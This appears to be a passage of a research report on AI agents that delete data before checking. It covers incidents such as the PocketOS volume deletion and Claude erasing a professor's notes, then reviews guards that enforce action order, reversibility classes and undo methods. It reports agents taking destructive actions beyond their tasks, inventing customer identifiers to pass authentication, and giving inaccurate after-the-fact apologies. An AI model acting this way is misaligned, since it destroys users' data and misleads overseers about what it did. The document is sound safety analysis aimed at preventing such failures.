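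According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), the agent had looked through the material and found one wrong page reference, but had not edited the notes. It reported the deletion before Baude noticed, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. The account doesn't include the command that deleted the files or its intended purpose. Cross adds that Baude has not disclosed the model or the software that gave it access to his files. Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting anything, so the deletion was either an extra step or a side effect of one, and it is impossible to say which check would have prevented it.

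### Why the agent acted, and why it cost so much

The table sorts the five cases by four contributing causes.

| Incident | Missing or late check | Probable false belief | Broad permissions | Backups in reach of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Does the new folder exist? | The folder was there | No sign of it | Not reported |
| PocketOS | What is the volume used for? | Only staging would be affected | Yes, a token for the whole account | Yes, but Railway could still recover the data |
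| Opus 5 and Prisma | Is this database safe to empty? | It was a scratch copy, or Prisma would not change it | Yes, direct access to the live data | No, some backups survived |
| The 48,218 files | Do any folders point to live files? | The mirror held only copies | Yes, it could delete the originals | Yes, the Git history |
| Baude's notes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, access to unrelated files | No, Dropbox kept old versions |

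A missing check and a false belief help to explain why an agent acted, while broad permissions and vulnerable backups explain the size of the loss. If its token had been limited to staging, the PocketOS agent might have made the same mistake without deleting anything of value. But narrow permissions would not have helped Gupta much, since the agent needed to move those files to do the job.

Crane and Railway each had reasons to emphasise different causes. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway and said that written rules for an agent can't be the only protection. Abdelwahab's post emphasises how agents misinterpret tasks and recommends Railway's own tools as a safer route. But neither disputes that the agent chose to delete the volume, that the token allowed it, and that the interface carried out the deletion at once.

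Some widely reported deletions resulted from a wrong target rather than the order of steps. In a case described by Docker, Claude generated a command to delete three project folders and added `~/`, the user's home directory, at the end. No check was due before this step, and running the command later would have caused the same loss. An August 2026 Tom's Hardware headline, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, attributes another such loss to a "fatal variable collision", apparently another command with the wrong target.

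### Do these cases fit ease-first order?

An agent that orders tasks by ease would delete before checking when deleting is easier. In the four cases with a known sequence, the agent acted before a necessary check, but the check would have been short. Listing the contents of a folder takes one command, and so does listing the junctions in a directory. The Prisma agent already had the address of the live database and only had to recognise it. Skipping these checks saved much less work than skipping the lookups in SafeActBench, where a typical task needed six or seven before the agent could act. Ease is therefore a weak explanation for these deletions, unless agents avoid even very small amounts of work.

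The PocketOS agent had to search for a token to delete the volume, which was more work than writing one message to ask Crane what to do. Perhaps deleting the volume still looked quicker than finding the cause of the mismatch, or perhaps the agent was avoiding a pause for human input. In either case, the job did not include a deletion, so this was not a matter of doing required steps in the wrong order.

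Ease of generation fits the Gemini case better. In ordinary instructions, commands to move files often come straight after the command that creates their folder, with no check in between. A model could therefore assign a high probability to the move command whether or not the folder exists. Nobody has measured this, but Gupta published what he describes as the full conversation, so a researcher could feed it to a language model and compare the probabilities of the move command and a command to list the folder. This would show which command was easier for that model to generate, though Gemini's probabilities might differ.

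A false belief could explain all four cases without any preference for easy steps. An agent that believes a folder exists has no reason to look for it. But a reluctance to check would also leave that belief uncorrected. A case reported by Futurism has the same ambiguity. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder holding nearly two decades of family photos. It wrote afterwards that its script had misidentified the folder as empty, in which case deleting it without looking would have been harmless.

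In Gupta's case, it would help to know what the agent saw when the command to create the folder failed. If it saw an error message, it ignored evidence it already had; otherwise, its belief that the folder existed was reasonable, although it could easily have checked.

### What an agent's apology can establish

Most of these stories became popular because of what the agent wrote afterwards, which is easy to mistake for testimony. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presented this as the agent being "on the record". Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness".

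A model generates an apology from the conversation so far, like any other text. The conversation contains the commands and their results, so the model can describe these accurately. It does not record why the model chose each command, so when a user asks for a reason, the model has to produce a plausible one. In the four-in-a-row experiments, even text that models wrote before choosing a move often had little influence on the choice, and an explanation written after a choice cannot have influenced it.

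An agent's explanation of its actions can also depend on its instructions and on how the question is worded. The PocketOS agent first quoted an emphatic rule against guessing, apparently from its own instructions, and then said that it had guessed. Given a different rule, it might have described the same command as haste or a misunderstanding. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so is "not wholly reliable".

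Parts of the explanation are still useful because someone can check them. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, and a log of its actions would show whether this is true. It also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible, but no log of commands can confirm it.

Gemini's apology appears to have misstated what happened to the files. The agent wrote that its commands had sent them "to an unknown location", as quoted in a discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a post by Gupta (username anuraag2601). According to Gupta's analysis, each file had overwritten the previous one. A user who believed the agent would have wasted time searching the disk.

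In the Prisma case, the September case and Baude's, the agent itself reported the damage. These early warnings were more valuable because they gave the user a chance to stop work before new files overwrote the deleted data. They count against the idea that the agent was trying to hide the deletion, but they are not evidence of why it deleted the data.

Even an accurate message can change in retelling. Sina's Chinese version of the message to Baude says the files had not yet been restored. In PC Format's Polish article *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), the agent says they could not be restored. The Chinese version fits better with the agent's question about Dropbox.

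### Why the reports give no failure rate

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they cover only some of the failures and don't record the total number of attempts. Nobody writes a news story when an agent clears a folder correctly. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178*, the Japanese page on Gupta's case, notes that the OECD's monitor collects its cases automatically from news sources, so its data has the same gaps.

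The incidents also exclude runs in which an agent skipped a check but lost nothing, and in the hypothetical data-moving job such runs far outnumbered the losses. So the incidents can't show how often agents skip checks, let alone how often they do so because the next step is easy.

These incidents can't be used to compare models either. Four of the five main cases involve Claude, but this could reflect how many people use Claude for work on files and code. A comparison would require knowing how many similar tasks each model had performed with similar permissions.

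Some losses blamed on agents turn out to have other causes. A Hacker News discussion from March 2026 covered a report that Claude Code kept erasing a developer's unsaved changes. The developer later found that their own background tool was erasing them by resetting the folder at regular intervals. Without that correction, the report would have looked much like the other cases.

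## Rules that force one action to come before another

The agents in the deletion incidents could skip a check because no software required one. Developers can require one with a program that intercepts every tool call the agent proposes and compares it with written rules, such as "check the copy before deleting the original". In tests, these programs prevent agents from breaking the written order and often raise the number of tasks completed properly. But someone has to write the right rule, and an agent can sometimes satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose.

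### Why the program needs a record of earlier calls

Many permission systems evaluate each call separately. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the same request always gets the same answer, whatever the agent did before (InfoQ, 2026). Such a system can ban deletion or limit it to certain folders, but it can't enforce an order. "Check, delete" and "delete, check" contain the same two calls, so the system has to accept both sequences or reject both.

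The program therefore needs a record of earlier calls and rules about that record. Researchers often write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, and $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds now or later. $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ does, or throughout if $q$ never does. Two rules for the data-moving job might be:

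$$\neg\,\text{delete}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{copy checked}, \qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{delete} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{report}).$$

One rule might forbid an agent to delete a file until it has checked the copy, while another might require a report after every deletion. A program can enforce the first rule as soon as the agent proposes to delete. It can't tell whether the agent has broken the second until the run ends, because the report may still come. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) explains this for rules of this form. The second rule can't prevent the loss of a file, because it only governs what happens after the deletion.

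### How Agent-C checks a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system built around rules about the order of an agent's actions. A Before rule specifies what must happen before an action, and an After rule specifies what must follow it. One of the paper's test policies requires a shop's customer service agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges compliance, broke this policy by disclosing an order to someone it had not identified.

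In simplified form, Agent-C's rule for reading an order is:

```
Before( read_order(order),
        find_user(email) returned the owner of that order )
```

Suppose order 51 belongs to Ana and order 52 to Ben. Agent-C would treat the following calls like this:

| Proposed call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order 51 | Refused | No earlier call identified anyone |
| 2. Find user, with a mistyped email | Allowed, returns "user not found" | The rule does not restrict this call |
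| 3. Read order 51 | Refused | The lookup failed |
| 4. Find user, with Ana's email | Allowed, returns Ana | The rule does not restrict this call |
| 5. Read order 51 | Allowed | Ana owns it |
| 6. Read order 52 | Refused | Ben owns it |

A rule that mentioned only the names of the calls would have allowed calls 3 and 6.

Agent-C translates the rule into a formula. If $c_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $y_t$ is its output, then for every order $o$:

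$$\forall t\,\big[c_t = \text{read}(o) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t\,\big(c_{t'} = \text{find user} \wedge y_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)\big)\big].$$

Agent-C adds the past calls and the proposed call as further statements and passes everything to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They can't at call 1, because no earlier step exists, but they can at call 5, because step 4 meets the condition. The solver allows for future steps, so an After rule does not block a call if some continuation could satisfy the rule.

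When Agent-C refuses a call from an open model, it goes back to the start of the tool's name, makes the same violation less probable and lets the model write another call. Commercial models such as GPT-5 don't give it enough access to do this, so it has to discard the whole answer and prompt the model again. If the model still produces no permitted call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C sends it an error message with possible reasons. The small model Qwen3-8B succeeded at 42.1% of the shop tasks when Agent-C went back within the text, compared with 36.5% when it prompted the model again.

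An open model guarded by Agent-C can still choose the call that is easiest to generate, but only from the permitted calls. Similarly, an agent can safely take the easiest step among those whose prerequisites are complete.

### Compliance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). For each business, they added 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all the tasks, Agent-C raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The table covers only the ordinary tasks, and a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and follows the policy.

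| Model and tasks | Compliant, no guard (%) | Successful, no guard (%) | Successful with Agent-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The original abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that average success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A later abstract reports rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%, respectively. The later figures match the table if every task counts equally. The gains in both abstracts are between three and five percentage points.

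Agent-C's 100% compliance follows from its design, since Kamath and colleagues prove that any call it lets through keeps the run within the rules. An agent that did nothing would also break no Before rule, so success is the more informative measure.

An agent can succeed more often with fewer options, partly because of how success is defined. Without a guard, a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if the agent then completes the task. Agent-C blocks the call before it breaks the rule, so the agent can still do the missing step and finish properly. The rules also exclude some calls that would have been wrong anyway, such as a refund to the wrong payment method.

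For the stronger models, this happened less often than the compliance figures suggest. On the airline tasks, Agent-C made the remaining 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs compliant, but success rose by only 1.5 points, so few of those runs seem to have become successes.

A guard can also leave agents stuck. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench, using a second prompt to the same model as the verifier. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a refusal, they succeeded at most 21% of the time. Because the models were weak and the verifier could be wrong, these results don't show that formal rules would fail in the same way.

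Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often repeat a blocked call if the guard does not help them make progress. Their system names the missing step, such as checking a trip's distance before booking it. This raised the share of AgentOrca's bank tasks that Llama 3.1 passed in all five attempts from 0% to 76%, and the share for the newer Qwen3.6 from 82% to 90%.

### One set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

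Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal-logic rules for three purposes: to score finished runs, to block calls and to train a model. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the broken rules}}{\text{weight of all the rules}}.$$

If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the agent breaks the second, it scores 0.7. When the program blocks calls, it can use only rules whose violation is already certain, and it leaves the others until the end of the run.

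The test tasks are artificial. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do integer arithmetic, and each task takes 2 to 50 calls. Elkoussy and Perez compared runs without a guard to runs with one of two kinds of enforcement. In the first, the program blocks a bad call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it. In the second, repeated violations of the same rule end the run.

| Model | Order checks passed, no guard (%) | Correct answers, no guard (%) | Score, no guard | Score, warnings | Score, forced stops |
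|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69 | 43 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29 | 51 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 94 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11 | 33 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

All seven models did worst on the overall order of calls. They passed 86% to 98% of the checks on how often they used each tool, so they mostly made the right calls but in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes burdensome, for instance by issuing calls together that should come one after another. If so, the models are favoring ease of completion over the required order.

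DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the order checks. Many of the checks probably required an order that the answer did not depend on, because the benchmark derives its rules from a single correct run of each task. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models ignored real dependencies.

Warnings raised the scores of five models. Forced stops lowered the scores of three, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping partway can do harm if earlier calls have changed something, as in a half-finished transaction.

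The score also made up half of the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half depended on the answer and on similarity to the correct run. On 39 tasks with procedures absent from training, the model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. This is better evidence of learning than compliance under a guard, because the trained model had no guard to correct it. However, some of the improvement may have little to do with order, because the model also learned to stop making useless calls. Its average number of calls across the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

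### Ordering rules in Amazon's cloud

Companies can already buy this kind of enforcement. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that intercepts each tool request and allows or denies it. The service now also supports rules about earlier actions, written in Dogwood, a language AWS open-sourced in August 2026. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour.

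AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up in the same session. This prevents transfers to an account number the model has made up. Another example lets an agent read a balance only after it has requested a transfer. This example is meant to illustrate the syntax, but it also shows that the service will enforce an order even if it is pointless.

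Rule writers have to decide whether the earlier action must have succeeded. A rule can require either a request, which shows only that the agent was allowed to try that action, or a response, which the service records once the tool returns successfully. In SafeActBench, agents often requested a decisive record, did not get it and acted anyway. A rule that required a response would have stopped them only if the tool reported the missing record as an error. If the tool returned an empty result, the rule would also have to check the content of the response.

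The service records a response shortly after the call finishes, so an agent should wait for that record before taking the next step. The ToolSandbox agents that issued dependent calls together would probably be refused. The service considers only records from the current session and the past 24 hours, so last weekend's backup could not satisfy a rule. An agent that starts a new session must get its earlier approvals again. But the new session also resets any limit on the number of transfers, and AWS warns against relying on such limits for security.

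### Writing the right rule

A rule protects only against the mistakes its writer foresaw. In the Gemini CLI case, a rule to confirm that the destination exists before moving files into it would have saved the files. To prevent the Prisma failure, the rule's writer would have had to know that a command named "diff" can empty a database. The PocketOS agent sent its delete command directly to Railway, so a rule about a named deletion tool might not have covered it.

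Translating a written policy into logic can introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL kept the original meaning. PDDL describes whole planning problems, so ordering rules may be easier to translate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop policy for Agent-C, Qwen3-8B scored the same as with handwritten rules, although the translation contained unnecessary checks. In MENTOR, Claude Opus 5 drafts the rules and revises them against test runs, but Anand and colleagues say this does not guarantee that the rules are correct.

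A rule can also block a legitimate alternative. The shop policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and zip code. Kamath and colleagues' example rule includes only the email lookup, so on its own it would block a customer who had identified themselves by name and zip code. Adding the name and zip code lookup with an "or" fixes this case, but whoever writes the rule has to think of every acceptable alternative.

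### Following the order without doing the work

An agent can take the steps in the right order and still leave the work undone. A backup command that produces an unusable file still satisfies the rule "back up before deleting". Requiring a test of the backup helps only if the test would detect an unusable file.

Sah and colleagues found a version of this problem in identity checks, where their agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. This caused most of the violations in otherwise successful runs. Agent-C's ownership rule would catch an invented identifier that did not match the order. But for actions that need the customer's consent, Agent-C relies on a tool that only records approval, so an agent that called it without asking the customer would appear to have followed the rule.

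Some steps also leave no tool call to check. In phone support, the agent may have to ask the customer to change a setting and report what happened. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 114 such telecom tasks and measured the share it completed in all four attempts. A guard that checked only calls that change the company's records raised the share from 19% to 20%. The paper's own system, in which a second copy of the model tracks the whole procedure and supplies the next step, raised it to 61%.

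### Compliance without understanding

An agent may follow the required order only because a guard enforces it, without understanding the dependency. Kang and colleagues tested this on 40 of the telecom tasks by putting the full graph of the procedure in the agent's prompt and removing the outside help. The agent then completed 32.5% of the tasks in all four attempts, compared with 25% without the graph and 67.5% with the full system. On 40 shop tasks, adding the graph to the prompt lowered the share completed in all four attempts from 57.5% to 35%. As in the Plan-over-Graph tests, the model did not reliably follow the dependencies it was given.

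A guard's refusals are better evidence of how the agent itself orders steps than the agent's final compliance is, because each refusal records a step the agent tried to take too early. None of these studies compares the refusals with how much work the missing step required. In the shop example, identifying the customer and reading the order take one call each, so they are about equally easy. Researchers could run the test that SafeActBench lacks by using a guard, varying the length of the required check, and counting the refusals.

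## Holding back, verifying and undoing irreversible actions

Nobody can write an ordering rule for every file or account an agent might touch. When no rule applies, an agent can still consider whether it could undo an action. If not, it can postpone the action, look for reasons against it, or ask a person. Some of these methods correct a bad order, while others only limit the damage it does.

### Can the agent undo it?

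Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

- Idempotent: the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. (Elsewhere, the word means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
- Reversible: another action undoes it exactly, as when an agent creates a file and can delete it.
- Compensable: nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
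- Irreversible: no remedy exists, or only at a prohibitive cost, as with a settled payment.

The reversibility ratio of a task $T$ is the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent and reversible tools}}{\text{number of all tools}}.$$

The data-moving job shows how the classes work if each step has its own tool:

| Step | Class | Reason |
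|---|---|---|
| Back up the data | Reversible | The agent can delete the backup, unless it replaced an older one |
| Verify the backup | Idempotent | The agent only reads |
| Copy the data | Reversible | The agent can delete the copy |
| Check the copy | Idempotent | The agent only reads |
| Delete the original | Irreversible or reversible | It depends on whether a good backup or copy exists |

The ratio is 0.8 if the deletion is irreversible and 1 if a good backup exists. Here the ratio depends on what the agent has already done, whereas Zhai and colleagues treat it as fixed before the task begins.

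The ratio can't distinguish a good order from a bad one, because it counts the same tools either way. Zhai and colleagues infer from it that a run of $n$ steps contains on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that are costly to reverse. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with a ratio of 0.8 that reads 19 files and deletes one has taken one such action, while the formula predicts at least four.

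In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their extra class, R3, covers actions whose reversal needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The PocketOS deletion fits R3 because only Railway could restore the database. An action counts as exactly restorable (R1) only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

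A tool's name is often not enough to classify it by how hard its actions are to undo. For instance, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. People also find the classes hard to apply. Sufi reviewed 148 draft labels with the help of AI suggestions and agreed with only 75. Of the other 73, Sufi changed 67 to a class that is harder to undo.

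### Leaving the irreversible step until late

These classes suggest a default order. The agent first gathers information, which *Before Agents Decide* (2026) calls epistemic action, then takes the reversible steps, and leaves the irreversible ones until as late as their purpose allows. An irreversible step may still have to come before other steps. For example, a caterer may not start work until the agent has paid a deposit.

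Delaying an irreversible action gives the agent more time to find a mistake and the user more time to change the request. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which later corrections are possible. In a simulation without a real language model, Zhai and colleagues varied when a user changed the request. Their recovery method discarded no work when the change came before any compensable or irreversible action, but an average of 2.1 steps when it came after all of them. Changes that late also made the result worse under every method they tried.

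This default helps an agent that has planned the checks in the data-moving job but doesn't realise that the deletion depends on them. It doesn't help an agent that knows every dependency, because every valid order already ends with the deletion, and it can't help if the plan contains no checks.

Holding back irreversible actions also limits the harm from ordering tasks by ease. An agent that starts with the easiest reversible steps may have to redo some work, but it can still recover. It runs a delete command only after the other steps are done, even if the command is short.

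### When waiting or looking closes an option

Some actions have a deadline, which *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) represents by giving each action a latest start time. An agent that plans for too long may finish with a good plan it can no longer carry out. The planner in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) can therefore start acting before its plan is complete. When time was tight, it did better than a planner that had to finish planning before acting.

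A rough calculation shows when to wait. Let $e$ be the chance that a check finds a serious error, $L$ the loss this would prevent, $q$ the chance that the option disappears during the check, and $V$ the cost of missing it. Checking first is better if

$$eL > qV.$$

Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable $400 ticket, and there is a 10% chance that a check will show the date is wrong. Checking first saves an expected $40. If there is a 5% chance that the last seat sells during the check, and missing the trip would cost $500, waiting has an expected cost of $25, so the agent should check. If that chance is 20%, the expected cost is $100 and the agent should buy without checking. A refundable ticket might remove the need to choose.

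A check can also come too early. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation. Another process then changes the snapshot's status, and the agent acts on a fact that is no longer true. The agent should therefore make the final check just before the action, even if it made the same check an hour earlier.

In rare cases, checking something removes an option, as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this with an artificial time-travel rule that lets an agent go back and change anything in the past except what it has already read about. In one story, a dance happens only if a dragon's head was loaded onto a van. Looking at a photo taken after the van left lowers the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%, because the photo will probably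 show that the head was left behind.

In stories with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 39%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek Flash. Sonnet and Luna could apply the rule, since they correctly identified afterwards which changes would fail. Adding a short note under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible cut the rates to 1% for Sonnet and 6% for Luna. The note did not identify the harmful record, so the models could work that out when reminded at the point of choice.

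### Looking for evidence against an action

Ordinary checks test whether the conditions for an action hold, but a wrong action can pass all of them. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of splitting a dinner bill. An agent may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

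Their system, BLACKSWAN, holds back every action that would change data and has the agent try to prove it wrong:

1. The agent states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways the action could be wrong, without looking anything up.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or by reading more data.
4. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a different action. Otherwise, the original action goes ahead.

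If an agent in the data-moving job proposed deletion right after copying, it might suspect that the copy was incomplete. It would test this by checking the copy, so the check would come before the deletion. If the agent found that no backup existed, it could propose making one instead. BLACKSWAN can therefore correct the order without a written rule, provided the agent suspects the right problem.

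Oh and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The table gives the percentage of 417 difficult tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed. ACCORD is an earlier method that looks for evidence supporting an action.

| Method | With the model's thinking mode | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no verification | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACCORD, as rebuilt by Oh and colleagues | 63.5 | 55.0 |
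| BLACKSWAN | 84.7 | 81.5 |

ACCORD's developers had reported 69.8% for their own version with thinking, which is still well below BLACKSWAN.

Looking for evidence against an action helped only when agents wrote down their suspicions before testing them. With thinking turned off, agents that did so completed 81.6% of tasks when they looked for evidence against the action and 76.0% when they looked for evidence in favour. When they formed their suspicions during testing, the two approaches scored 72.7% and 72.6%. An agent that raises and checks concerns at the same time may prefer the ones that are easy to dismiss, which would be a way of choosing checks by ease.

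With three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. It also holds back reversible actions, so applying the procedure only to compensable and irreversible ones would probably save much of the cost.

BLACKSWAN is weakest when the agent never proposes a necessary action, because it then has nothing to examine. It still left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. A weakness that matters more for deletion is that BLACKSWAN doesn't block an action when the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion about it. If the agent treated a missing decisive record as an unresolved suspicion, BLACKSWAN could therefore let it act without that record, as agents did in SafeActBench. Blocking irreversible actions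 until someone resolves the doubt would be safer.

### Checking that a command is valid

Commands can also be checked without a language model, which takes much less compute. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tests whether a command's syntax is correct, whether the program exists, and whether it accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, these checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. A typical check took under three milliseconds.

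The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the options check, which relies on incomplete help pages. Four in five test commands were invalid, but an agent's real commands would presumably be valid far more often. If 20 of 1,000 commands were invalid, the full set of checks would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag 98 valid ones. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and warning about doubtful options.

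None of this detects a premature step. A command with correct syntax can still delete the only copy of a file or empty a live database, as one Prisma command did.

Althoubi's tests of code edits are more relevant to task order. If an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52 but another edit first adds a line above them, the planned edit changes the wrong lines. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that had to match the surrounding text exactly failed with an error instead, so the agent could notice the mistake and read the file again.

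### Undoing earlier steps when a later one fails

Databases have long used a method called a saga for jobs that are too long to treat as a single operation. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to groups of language model agents. Each action $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$, such as cancelling a booking. If the fourth action fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the first three in reverse order:

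$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3,\ T_4\ \text{fails},\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

One example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the hotel in Cologne is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, then plans the affected part again. It also keeps a dependency graph to identify which bookings a failure affects.

Compensation limits the damage from a bad order, but the order still matters. Suppose the flight costs $600 and is nonrefundable, the hotel reservations can be canceled for free, and there is a 10% chance that a hotel will be full and the trip will have to be called off. Booking the flight first loses $60 on average, while reserving the hotels first loses nothing.

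The experiments in *SagaLLM* provide little evidence about how well cancellation works. In one case from March 2025, a family had to replan Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7's plan left the turkey unattended in the oven and scheduled dinner half an hour late, despite explicit instructions on both points. SagaLLM stores such constraints outside the conversation and has separate agents check the new plan, which could catch a bad order before anything needs undoing, though one schedule is too few to tell how often this succeeds.

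Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved version removed the agent's edit but erased the other person's change too. Merging the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the safer methods left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

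### Finding the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. People first write down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR uses this information and the current state to build a sequence of undo steps $\pi$. Each step $u$ has a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

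$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR rejects the action if it can't find a complete sequence or if the sequence's score is below 0.80. For example, a sequence whose steps score 0.99 and 0.855 passes, but adding a step that scores 0 makes it fail.

Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B rising from 0.35 to 0.46. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. On those tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that the customers may have wanted.

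The undo sequences may not have caused the airline gains. A version of POLAR that refused almost every change to the data improved Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a separate run. In addition, the reward measures how many tasks were completed and doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

Refusing an action doesn't necessarily put it in the right order. If POLAR had a way to restore a file from a backup, it could refuse a deletion until the backup existed, which would correct the order. But it refuses a payment that nobody can reverse whether or not the agent has made every necessary check, even if the task requires that payment.

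### Why neither method can recall an email

Once someone has read an email, restoring the sender's files doesn't change what the reader knows. In a saga, the compensating action can only be another message, such as a correction. POLAR gives actions with outside effects a score of 0, so it can stop an email before the agent sends it but can't recall it afterward.

Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4. Either classification can be reasonable, depending on the email's content. A correction is usually enough for a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's medical history.

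Checking after the call can at least prevent a second email. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, consider a tool that sends a welcome message but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again sends a duplicate. Their software checks whether the original message went out before trying again, and in simulated runs this reduced duplicates without much change in task success. The check would not help if the agent had sent the first message too early.

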